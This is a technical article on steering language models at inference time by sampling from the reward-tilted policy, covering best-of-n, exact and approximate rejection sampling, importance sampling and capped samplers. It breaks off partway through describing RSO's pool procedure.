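# Soft best-of-n and exact rejection sampling from the reward-tilted policy

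## The reward-tilted policy and best-of-n sampling

Soft best-of-n and exact rejection sampling steer a language model towards better responses without retraining it. Both methods draw responses to a prompt, score them, and return one chosen at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Both target the reward-tilted policy, a probability distribution over responses that raises the odds of high-scoring ones by a precise amount.

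A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. These distributions determine the probability π(y) of every complete response y. The distribution π is called the base policy, since "policy" in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. A second model, the reward model, assigns each complete response y a number r(y), its reward. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that a higher reward predicts that people would prefer the response. The prompt is fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it.

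### The objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the problem with maximising average reward alone. The distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, so the model gives that response every time. This collapse comes from the objective rather than from errors in the scores, so even a flawless reward model would not prevent it. They grant that in translation or summarisation one might want only the single best output, but argue that even there a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is.

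The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base policy. The price is the KL divergence, which for a new policy q is

KL(q, π) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π(y) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average log density ratio over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is then

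J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q, π),

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q and the temperature β > 0 sets the price. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, place this problem at the core of most methods for aligning language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The solution is the tilted policy:

π_β(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y) exp(r(y)/β).

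The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has it in much this form. Taking logarithms of the definition and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in log π(y) cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, π_β).

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so q = π_β is the only maximiser. By the same identity, any other policy q falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(q, π_β). A policy that is at least as close to the base policy in KL divergence as π_β is cannot have a higher average reward, since it would then have a higher objective value than π_β.

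For any two responses y and y′, Z drops out of the comparison:

π_β(y) / π_β(y′) = [π(y) / π(y′)] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. As β goes to infinity the exponential factor goes to 1 and the base policy returns. As β goes to zero, every response below the maximum loses its share to the top one, and the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe sets in. (If several responses tie for the top, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities.)

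*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses a toy model small enough to work through by hand, with three possible responses. Here are the model's tilted policies at several temperatures.

| | Response A (reward 0.016) | Response B (reward 0.164) | Response C (reward 0.820) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (β → ∞) | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| β = 1 | 0.686 | 0.212 | 0.102 |
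| β = 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.529 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.990 |

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues write λ for the temperature. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, write β for the inverse temperature, so a large β tilts the policy strongly towards high reward.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, in which the base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and Z normalises the result. This interpretation separates choosing a target distribution from drawing samples from it, and either step can fail on its own. For example, a sampler may draw exactly from the tilted policy and still return bad responses because the reward was wrong.

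### Why nobody can sample it directly

The formula for π_β is explicit, but it contains Z, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens each. Generating from π_β token by token does not avoid the sum, because each next-token probability depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all possible completions, and the reward model scores only finished responses.

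One could estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over draws from the base policy, but the estimate can be far off when a rare response contributes most of Z. In the toy model at β = 0.1, response C contributes 99% of Z, yet the base policy produces it only once in twenty draws on average. A small batch that misses C gives an estimate roughly ninety times too low. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) says that estimating Z for language models takes a lot of computation, and it bases its training method on comparisons between two responses, in which Z cancels.

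We can still draw whole responses from the base policy and score them. Exact rejection sampling accepts or rejects these responses one at a time, while soft best-of-n chooses randomly among a fixed number of them, with weights based on reward. The simplest such method, best-of-n sampling, has been used with language models for longer than either and has no temperature.

### Best-of-n and its distance from the base policy

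Best-of-n draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no training and no knowledge of Z, and its only setting is n.

Its distribution has a simple form when rewards are continuous and ties never happen. Let u be the fraction of base-policy responses that score below y. For best-of-n to return y, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so the density ratio is n·u^(n−1), as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it. The KL divergence follows. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, and so

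KL(best-of-n, π) = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table also lists the win rate, the chance that a best-of-n response scores at least as high as a fresh draw from the base policy. Gui and colleagues show that this rate equals n/(n + 1) under the same conditions.

| n | log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% |
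| 64 | 3.175 | 98.5% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n, and its KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. But the formula grows without limit as n increases, and gives 3.175 nats at n = 64. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the upper bound to rewards with ties and to infinite response spaces, and confirmed that equality holds when rewards are continuous and each reward value belongs to only one response.

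The formula's error depends on the task. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.008 nats at n = 64, so it is nearly exact for long free-form text with a finely graded reward. It fails for short answers that the model often repeats. It also fails when the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, because the KL divergence of best-of-n then cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability that the base policy is right.

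### How best-of-n differs from the tilted policy

Best-of-n sampling and the reward-tilted policy both multiply the base probability of each response by a factor that rises with its reward. In best-of-n, this factor depends only on the response's rank among the others, while in the tilted policy it depends on the size of the reward. Widening the reward gap between the best and second-best responses therefore moves the tilted policy towards the best response but leaves best-of-n unchanged.

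In the toy model above, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.316, 0.498 and 0.185. The tilted policy at β = 0.25 gives A almost the same probability, 0.318, but gives C 0.529, nearly three times as much as best-of-4. No other temperature makes the two distributions match, because matching the odds of B against A requires β ≈ 0.08 and matching the odds of C against B requires β ≈ 1.65. Best-of-4 also has a lower average reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence from the base policy. At 0.425 nats, best-of-4 averages 0.239 and the tilted policy (β ≈ 0.34) averages 0.318. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues find that best-of-n comes close to the tilted policy's reward-KL frontier in this example only at around n = 50.

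Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the KL divergence per token between the two distributions approaches zero as responses grow longer, provided that tokens are independent, rewards add up over tokens, and n grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended this to text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier ones. They also showed that, for one-token outputs with continuous rewards, the two distributions match exactly only if the gap between the maximum reward and a base-policy response's reward is exponentially distributed with mean (n − 1)β.

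The two policies agree when n·u^(n−1) is proportional to exp(r/β), so u must be proportional to exp( r / ((n − 1)β) ). There is no reason to expect a trained reward model to produce that shape on a given prompt, let alone on every prompt.

The limit theorem only concerns the KL divergence divided by the number of tokens, so the divergence between whole responses may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length. It also requires an impractical number of draws. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs n = e^10, or about 22,000. Yang and colleagues' numerical checks, which used randomly generated base policies and rewards, are more encouraging. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. However, random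 rewards are an easy test, and these checks don't show what happens when a few rare responses score far above the rest, as C does in the toy model.

Best-of-n does much better in a different comparison by Gui and colleagues, who ask which policy has the highest win rate against the base policy at a given KL divergence. The optimal policy is again a tilted policy, but with the percentile u in place of the reward. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower, and the gap is widest at n = 2. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal when only how often a response wins matters, not by how much.

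Which of these goals is better is debatable. Gui and colleagues point out that comparisons between responses determine the reward only up to an order-preserving change of scale, so an average of rewards may have no clear meaning. The usual answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train most reward models. It gives the scale a meaning by assuming that the odds of people preferring one response to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. The tilted policy is a natural target to the extent that this assumption holds, but Gui and colleagues doubt that one can easily tell when it does.

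### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Many researchers who train language models call best-of-n "rejection sampling". *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), the report on Meta's family of open models, describes "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" as drawing K outputs, selecting the one with the highest reward and training the model on the selected outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term the same way.

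In statistics, rejection sampling refers to a procedure that John von Neumann published in 1951, which accepts or rejects each draw at random so that the accepted draws follow a chosen target distribution exactly. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that best-of-n can differ from this procedure. Best-of-n always returns a response after n draws but has no target temperature, while von Neumann's procedure has a target but takes a number of draws that can't be known in advance.

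The two meanings of rejection sampling coincide when the reward is pass or fail. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a training method, also called rejection sampling, that draws n answers to a problem and typically keeps only the correct ones. Each correct answer it keeps is an exact sample from the base policy restricted to correct answers, which is the limit of the tilted policy as β goes to zero.

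## Exact rejection sampling and its falling acceptance rate, 1951 to 2023

Exact rejection sampling accepts each draw from the base policy with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any response to the prompt can have. The first accepted response is an exact sample from the tilted policy, but for some prompts and temperatures, getting one takes tens of thousands of draws on average.

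### Von Neumann's method

John von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951, reprinted 1961) describes how an early computer could produce random numbers that follow a given density f on the interval from 0 to 1. The standard method passed a uniform random number through the inverse of f's cumulative distribution, which was cumbersome to compute. Von Neumann proposed choosing a scaling factor c small enough that c·f(x) never exceeds 1, then drawing two uniform random numbers, X and Y. If Y is at most c·f(X), the computer keeps X; otherwise it discards both and draws a new pair. The chance of keeping X is proportional to f(X), so the kept numbers follow f.

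If each pair is a point in the unit square, the rule keeps the points that lie under the curve c·f. The area under that curve is c, since a density has total area 1, so the rule accepts a fraction c of the pairs. The largest permissible c is 1 divided by the peak of f, so the rule can accept almost all pairs when the density is nearly flat but must reject most of them when it has a sharp peak. Von Neumann knew that this inefficiency could matter. A related scheme of his for exponentially distributed numbers used about six uniform numbers for each one it produced, and a truncated power series was slightly faster than that scheme on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

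The proposals need not be uniform. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) give the general form in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. The sampler draws from a proposal distribution and accepts each draw with probability equal to the ratio of the target density to the proposal density, divided by a number M that this ratio never exceeds.

### Applying it to the tilted policy

Under the tilted policy, a response y has density ratio exp(r(y)/β)/Z. This rises with the reward, so its largest value is M = exp(r_max/β)/Z. Dividing the ratio by M gives the acceptance probability, and Z cancels:

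[exp(r(y)/β) / Z] / [exp(r_max/β) / Z] = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β ).

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a response y from the base policy.
2. Score it with the reward model.
3. Draw a uniform random number u between 0 and 1.
4. If u ≤ exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), return y and stop. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Exact rejection sampling always accepts a top-scoring response. A response that scores β below the top is accepted 37% of the time, and one that scores 5β below is accepted less than 1% of the time.

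Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, prove for this setting that the returned response follows the tilted policy. The chance that a single draw produces y and that y then passes is

π(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = Z exp(−r_max/β) × π_β(y).

Summing the chance of drawing and accepting y over all responses gives the acceptance rate, a = Z exp(−r_max/β), because the probabilities π_β(y) sum to 1. Dividing the chance for y by a gives π_β(y), so this is the probability of y given that the draw is accepted. The draws are independent, so this holds however many draws the sampler takes.

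The sampler needs 1/a draws on average. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − a)^n, which is at most exp(−a·n). The sampler therefore needs more than three times the average number of draws at most about 5% of the time.

In the three-response toy model at β = 0.25, the sampler accepts response A 4.0% of the time, B 7.3% of the time and C always. Out of 1,000 draws, the base policy produces about 750 As, 200 Bs and 50 Cs, and the sampler accepts about 30 As, 14.5 Bs and all 50 Cs. The accepted responses are 31.8% A, 15.3% B and 52.9% C, which is exactly the tilted policy at that temperature. About 95 of the 1,000 draws are accepted, so one accepted sample takes 10.6 draws on average.

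The sampler never uses Z, but it does need r_max, or at least some number B that no reward exceeds. With B in place of r_max, the acceptance probability becomes

exp((r − B)/β) = exp(−(B − r_max)/β) × exp((r − r_max)/β).

Setting B above the maximum reward r_max lowers every response's chance of acceptance by the same factor, so the output still follows the tilted policy exactly, but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp((B − r_max)/β). For a reward model that gives scores between 0 and 1, B = 1 is always safe. If the best response to a prompt scores 0.8, however, this choice multiplies the expected number of draws by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.05.

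The guarantee fails if B is too low, because responses that score above B would need acceptance probabilities above 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a version that truncates these probabilities at 1. In this version, a high threshold requires many draws, while a low one biases the output away from the target. Liu and colleagues, among others, estimate the maximum score from the responses already drawn, accepting some bias.

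### What sets the acceptance rate

Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy, the acceptance rate is

a = E_π[ exp((r − r_max)/β) ].

Its inverse, 1/a, is also the largest density ratio M. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy is the average of r/β − log Z under the tilted policy. Using this to eliminate Z gives

log(1/a) = KL(π_β, π) + ( r_max − E_{π_β}[r] ) / β.

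Neither term can be negative, so the expected number of draws is at least exp(KL). The second term is the maximum reward minus the tilted policy's average reward, divided by β. This gap increases the expected number of draws because the sampler compares every draw with the best possible response, even if the tilted policy would rarely return that response. In the toy model at β = 0.25, the two terms are 0.93 and 1.43, and exp(2.36) gives the 10.6 draws.

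Lowering β never reduces the expected number of proposals per accepted sample, 1/a. As 1/β grows, log(1/a) rises at the rate r_max − E_{π_β}[r], so the number of proposals keeps increasing until the tilted policy's average reward reaches the maximum. Liu and colleagues treat β as a measure of trust and recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust, which is also when exact sampling needs the most proposals.

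The acceptance rate a has two simple lower bounds. No response scores below r_min, so a is at least exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β). With a reward range of 1, the expected number of draws is therefore at most 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Responses that score r_max always pass, so a is also at least their total probability under the base policy, and it falls to exactly this probability as β goes to zero. Liu and colleagues equate this limit with keeping the top k of N responses, which fits their version because it takes the maximum over a fixed set of 64 candidates. With the true r_max, the sampler in this limit keeps going until it draws a response that scores r_max.

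Xiong and colleagues illustrate the collapse with a reward gap of 1 between the average and best responses, which at a temperature of 0.1 gives an acceptance rate of about 0.00004. This figure is exp(−10), which is correct only if the average of exp(r/β) equals its value at the average reward. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so their formula gives a third lower bound on the acceptance rate rather than an estimate. The bound is accurate when nearly all responses score about the same, far below the top, but it can be too low by orders of magnitude when even a small share of responses score near the top.

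### Three reward distributions

Three simple cases show how much depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

In the first case, rewards under the base policy are uniform between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the average of exp((r − 1)/0.1) is 0.1 × (1 − exp(−10)), so the acceptance rate a is almost exactly 0.1 and the sampler needs 10 draws on average. The average reward is 0.5 below the maximum, so the formula of Xiong and colleagues would give 148 draws.

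Next, suppose that 5% of responses are correct and have reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. At β = 0.1, the sampler accepts a wrong answer with probability exp(−10), so a = 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.05004, and it needs about 20 draws on average. Nearly all of these are wrong answers that it rejects. The gap between the average and the best reward is now 0.95, so the same formula would give more than 13,000 draws.

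The last case has a long, thin upper tail. Rewards follow a standard normal distribution with everything above 4 cut off. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the acceptance rate is

a = exp( 1/(2β²) − 4/β ) × Φ(4 − 1/β) / Φ(4).

This gives about 46,000 draws per accepted response at β = 0.1 and about 410 at β = 0.5. Only one base-policy response in 61,000 scores within 0.1 of the cap.

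| Rewards under the base policy | β | Expected draws, 1/a | KL(tilted, base), nats | Shortfall from r_max, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.99 | 0.01 |
| Standard normal cut off at 4 | 0.1 | 46,000 | 9.15 | 1.58 |
| Standard normal cut off at 4 | 0.5 | 410 | 1.91 | 4.11 |

In the last row, the KL divergence accounts for a factor of about 7 and the shortfall for a factor of 60. At β = 0.5 the tilted policy is roughly a normal distribution centred on 2, so its samples are seldom near 4. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 adds only responses that the base policy produces less than once in 30,000 draws. This hardly changes the tilted policy, but it raises the number of draws needed for every sample from about 410 to about 3,000. Without a cut-off the tilted policy still exists, but r_max is infinite,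 so exact rejection sampling is impossible.

The acceptance rate collapses only when the reward range is wide relative to β and few or no responses attain the top score. In the first two cases, the range is ten times β, but enough responses score near the top to keep the number of samples needed low. When the range is narrow, even a very rare top score does little harm, because ordinary responses are accepted often enough.

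An extreme version of the correct-or-wrong case meets both conditions. If a correct answer has probability one in a million and β is 0.1, the sampler needs about 21,600 draws. Yet the tilted policy gives the correct answer only 2.2% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.19 nats. Returning the first draw would give nearly the same distribution.

### Whether a cleverer rule can do better

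No rule of the same kind can be exact and cheaper. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (2024) proves this for any procedure that draws in sequence, decides when to stop from what it has seen so far, and returns the latest draw. Let K be the number of draws and A any set of responses. The chance of returning something in A is at most the expected number of draws that land in A. Whether to make the next draw is settled before its outcome is known, so this expected number is E[K] × π(A). If the output follows the tilted policy, then

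π_β(A) ≤ E[K] × π(A).

If A is the set of top-scoring responses, where the density ratio is 1/a, then E[K] ≥ 1/a. Exact rejection sampling meets this bound, so any method that needs fewer draws on average must be inexact.

Block and Polyanskiy show that any rule that makes n draws from the base policy π and returns one of them has a density ratio to π of at most n. The rule can return a response in a set A only if at least one draw lands in A, and the chance of that is at most n × π(A). Best-of-n reaches this limit at the top of the reward distribution, where the reward quantile u is 1 and the density ratio n·u^(n−1) equals n.

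The limit implies a minimum error. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Let A be the set of responses whose density ratio under the tilted policy exceeds n. The tilted policy gives this set probability π_β(A), while a rule with n draws gives it at most n × π(A). The rule's total variation distance from the tilted policy is therefore at least

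π_β(A) − n × π(A) = E_π[ max(π_β/π − n, 0) ].

For the normal rewards at β = 0.1, even the best rule with 1,000 draws is at least 0.79 away from the tilted policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 draws, this lower bound falls to 0.33. At β = 0.5, it is 0.27 with 10 draws and 0.03 with 100, so an approximate sampler might get close with far fewer than 410 draws. The true minimum distance can be larger than the bound. For example, when 5% of answers are correct and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.50 with 10 draws, but the true minimum is 0.60 because ten draws contain a correct answer only 40% of the time.

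*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same quantity to study sampling from language models and relates it to "coverage", the probability under the target that the density ratio is at least n. Coverage is never smaller than the bound, because the bound subtracts what n draws could supply.

### Approximate rejection sampling

Block and Polyanskiy ask how many draws are enough to come within total variation distance ε of a target. They modify von Neumann's method slightly by picking a cut-off M, removing from the target every response whose density ratio exceeds M, and running ordinary rejection sampling on what remains. The removal introduces an error equal to the target's probability above the cut-off. With about M × log(1/δ) draws, the chance of accepting nothing is below δ, apart from a small correction for the removed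 probability.

Sampling from the target to within error ε takes roughly exp(KL/ε) draws in the worst case if only the KL divergence of the target from the base policy is known. Dividing by ε makes this number large, and an example shows why no method avoids it. Suppose the base policy produces a good answer with probability ε/n and the target produces one with probability 2ε. Any rule with n draws returns a good answer with probability at most n × ε/n = ε, so its error is at least ε. But the KL divergence of the target from the base policy is at most 2ε × log(2n), which stays small even when n is very large. For ε = 0.05, n can be 11,000 with a KL divergence of at most 1 nat. The example applies to reward tilting because every target is the tilted policy for a reward equal to β times the log density ratio of the target to the base policy.

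For KL divergence, Block and Polyanskiy's upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor in the exponent, although they call the bounds essentially matching. The example gives a lower bound of about exp(KL/2ε), and their theorem gives an upper bound of about exp(4KL/ε). At a KL of 1 nat and ε = 0.05, these are about 10^4 and more than 10^34. The result shows how the worst case grows, but it can't be used to choose n for a particular prompt.

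KL divergence gives such weak guarantees because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which barely registers a small part of the target with an enormous ratio. The chi-square divergence averages the squared ratio instead, and a bound on it brings the requirement down to about χ²/ε draws. (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* later used this divergence to regularise best-of-n.)

For a reward-tilted policy, the responses with the largest density ratios have the highest rewards, so cutting them off removes the best responses. This loss adds only as much to the total variation distance as any other error of the same probability. In the one-in-a-million case, removing the correct answer reduces the number of draws needed from 21,600 to one and adds an error of only 0.022, but the sampler then never returns a correct answer. A small total variation distance is therefore a poor guarantee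 when sampling is meant to find rare, excellent responses.

### Importance sampling and the exp(KL) threshold

Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives it a weight. To estimate the average of some quantity f under the tilted policy, one draws n responses from the base policy and averages f times the density ratio. When Z is unknown, one divides by the total weight instead:

estimate = Σ f(y_i) exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(y_i)/β).

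Soft best-of-n picks its response using these weights. Importance sampling uses them to estimate an average, and a sample large enough for that may be too small to produce a good single response.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is about exp(KL(target, base)), provided that the log density ratio stays close to its average under the target. With n = exp(KL + t) draws and a known Z, the average error is at most

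‖f‖ × ( exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ratio > KL + t/2) ),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f and the probability P is for responses from the target. They proved a similar result for the version that divides by the total weight.

Using fewer draws fails, by an argument close to the one for the density-ratio limit. Let n = exp(KL − t). The density ratio averages 1 under the base policy, so the chance that one draw has a ratio above exp(KL − t/2) is at most exp(−(KL − t/2)). The chance that any of the n draws does is at most n times this, or exp(−t/2). If the log ratio is concentrated, nearly all of the target's probability lies on responses with ratios above that level, so a typical sample of this size contains almost none of the responses that the target favours.

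Estimating Z is the case where f equals 1 everywhere, so a sample that is too small nearly always gives an estimate that is too low. In the toy model at β = 0.1, the threshold is about 18 draws, and smaller batches often miss response C.

All these sample requirements can be compared on an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis. The base distribution is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The target is the tilted policy when the reward is the number of heads and β ≈ 1.18. This reward is a sum over tosses, like a reward that is summed over tokens.

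| Goal | What sets the cost | Approximate draws |
|---|---|---|
| An exact sample | Largest density ratio, 1/a | 4 × 10^14 |
| A sample within total variation distance 0.05 | Largest ratio once sequences with more than 77 heads are removed | 1.5 million |
| An estimated average, judged by variance | 1 + chi-square divergence | 2.8 million |
| An estimated average, judged by Chatterjee and Diaconis | exp(KL) | 3,700 |

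The exact sampler needs so many draws because it compares each one with a run of 100 heads, which the target almost never produces. Giving up 5% of the target's probability reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of more than a hundred million.

The other three rows are always ordered exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ² ≤ 1/a, where χ² is the chi-square divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the first two quantities can be arbitrarily far apart, and that importance sampling can still work when the variance is infinite.

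The figure of 3,700 draws is the centre of a wide range, because the log density ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats under the target, or a factor of about 49 in the number of draws. For any tilted distribution, this standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the reward under the tilted policy divided by β. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their error bounds tight, so their theorem indicates only roughly how many draws are needed.

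The spread of the log ratio also explains why Block and Polyanskiy get exp(KL/ε) and Chatterjee and Diaconis get exp(KL). In the worst case for approximate sampling, the density ratio is enormous on a small part of the target and near 1 on the rest, so the log ratio is not concentrated. When the log ratio is concentrated, a cut-off slightly above exp(KL) removes little of the target, so approximate rejection sampling also needs a number of draws not far above exp(KL).

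Estimating the target's probability of a rare event to within a small relative error has a higher sample-size threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that one must then replace the target in the KL divergence with the target restricted to that event. In the one-in-a-million case, a single draw gives Z to within about 2%, but estimating how often the tilted policy answers correctly takes on the order of a million draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper and lower bounds for rare events left a gap, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closed with a necessary and sufficient condition.

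In practice nobody knows the KL divergence beforehand, so a common check is to estimate the variance from the draws and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this estimate can fall below the chosen tolerance at a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for sample sizes up to a million and did not reflect the actual error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on the KL divergence of the observed weights from equal weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect KL estimates from the same sample to have similar problems.

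They suggest increasing the sample size until the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, falls below a threshold such as 0.01. This check requires only the rewards and β, and it worked well in their coin example. It fails in another of their examples, where one very rare outcome holds half of the target's probability. It also fails with the one-in-a-million answer. A thousand draws will almost certainly all be wrong and carry equal weights, so the largest share is 0.001 and the sample passes the check even though it contains no correct answer.

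## Capped, staged and trained-proposal samplers, 2022 to 2024

Exact rejection sampling requires the maximum reward, r_max, which is usually unknown, and for some prompts it takes tens of thousands of draws. Researchers have tried to make it practical with methods that each give up some exactness: capping the reward, estimating r_max from a batch of candidates, lowering the temperature in stages, and training a model to propose better responses than the base policy does.

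### Capping the reward

The simplest repair is to pick a cap b, ignore r_max, and accept each draw with probability min(1, exp((r − b)/β)). A response that scores b or more always passes. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022), in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, call this quasi-rejection sampling. The first version of their paper, *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021), derives its output distribution for a general target. For the tilted policy, the chance that a single draw produces y and that y passes is

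π(y) min(1, exp((r(y) − b)/β)) = exp(−b/β) × π(y) exp(min(r(y), b)/β).

The factor exp(−b/β) is the same for every response, so the accepted responses exactly follow the tilted policy for the capped reward min(r, b). Responses with rewards at or below b keep the same relative odds as under the tilted policy for r. Responses with rewards above b are all treated as having reward b, so their relative odds are those of the base policy.

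The acceptance rate is Z_b exp(−b/β), where Z_b is the average of exp(min(r, b)/β) under the base policy. Here is the effect of the cap in the three-response toy model at β = 0.25.

| Cap b | Expected draws | Response A | Response B | Response C | Total variation distance from the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 1.5 | 0.624 | 0.301 | 0.075 | 0.453 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.558 | 0.269 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
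| 0.6 | 6.3 | 0.461 | 0.222 | 0.317 | 0.211 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 0.398 | 0.192 | 0.410 | 0.119 |
| 0.82 (= r_max) | 10.6 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.529 | 0 |

The cap works poorly here because more than half of the tilted policy's probability is on the top response. It works much better with the normal rewards cut off at 4. At β = 0.5, exact sampling takes about 410 draws. A cap of 3.5 reduces this to about 154 with an error of 0.014, and a cap of 3 reduces it to about 60 with an error of 0.06. The tilted policy rarely returns responses near the cut-off, so giving them all the same weight adds little error.

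Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most the tilted policy's total probability above the cap. Clipping the reward can only lower the normalising constant, so only responses above the cap can lose probability, and together they cannot lose more than they had. For the normal rewards with a cap of 3, the bound is 0.14, about twice the true error. In the toy model it is 0.529 for every cap from 0.164 up to just below 0.82, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. Block and Polyanskiy's method has the same kind of error, but it removes all responses above a cut-off, while a capped sampler can still return the best responses.

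A cap also works when r_max is infinite. Eikema and colleagues test this with a Poisson proposal of mean 10 and a Poisson target of mean 11. The target is the tilted policy when the reward is the count and β ≈ 10.5. A capped sampler comes within 0.0001 of this target in total variation while accepting a quarter of its draws.

Outside such textbook cases, one has to estimate the error from the draws. Write w = exp(r/β) for a draw's weight and c = exp(b/β) for the cap on the same scale. The estimate from N draws is

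(1/2N) Σ | w_i/Ẑ − min(w_i, c)/Ẑ_b |,

where Ẑ is the average of the weights and Ẑ_b is the average of the capped weights. Ẑ_b is fairly easy to estimate because no term exceeds c. Ẑ has no such protection. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million correct answer, a thousand draws would almost certainly miss it. The estimated error would then be zero for any cap, although a cap set at the reward of a wrong answer has a true error of 0.022.

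Eikema and colleagues also describe a way to choose the cap c during sampling. A draw with weight w and uniform random number u passes whenever w/u is greater than c, so storing w/u for each draw is enough to determine which would pass under any cap. The user sets a minimum acceptance rate, and the algorithm raises the cap as high as that rate allows, but never above the largest weight seen so far. It discards earlier acceptances that no longer pass. Because the cap depends on the draws it filters, the formula for a fixed cap holds only approximately.

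### Taking the maximum from a pool

A sampler can also use the highest score seen so far in place of r_max. Caffo, Booth and Davison proposed a general sampler of this kind in 2002. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 with Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), a training method that uses rejection sampling to collect its data. For each prompt, RSO draws 64 candidates and keeps 8.

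1. Find the highest reward among the candidates still in the pool.
2. Go through the pool and accept each candidate with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β).
3. Stop as soon as there are 8 accepted responses.
4. Otherwise, remove the accepted candidates from the pool and go back to step 1.

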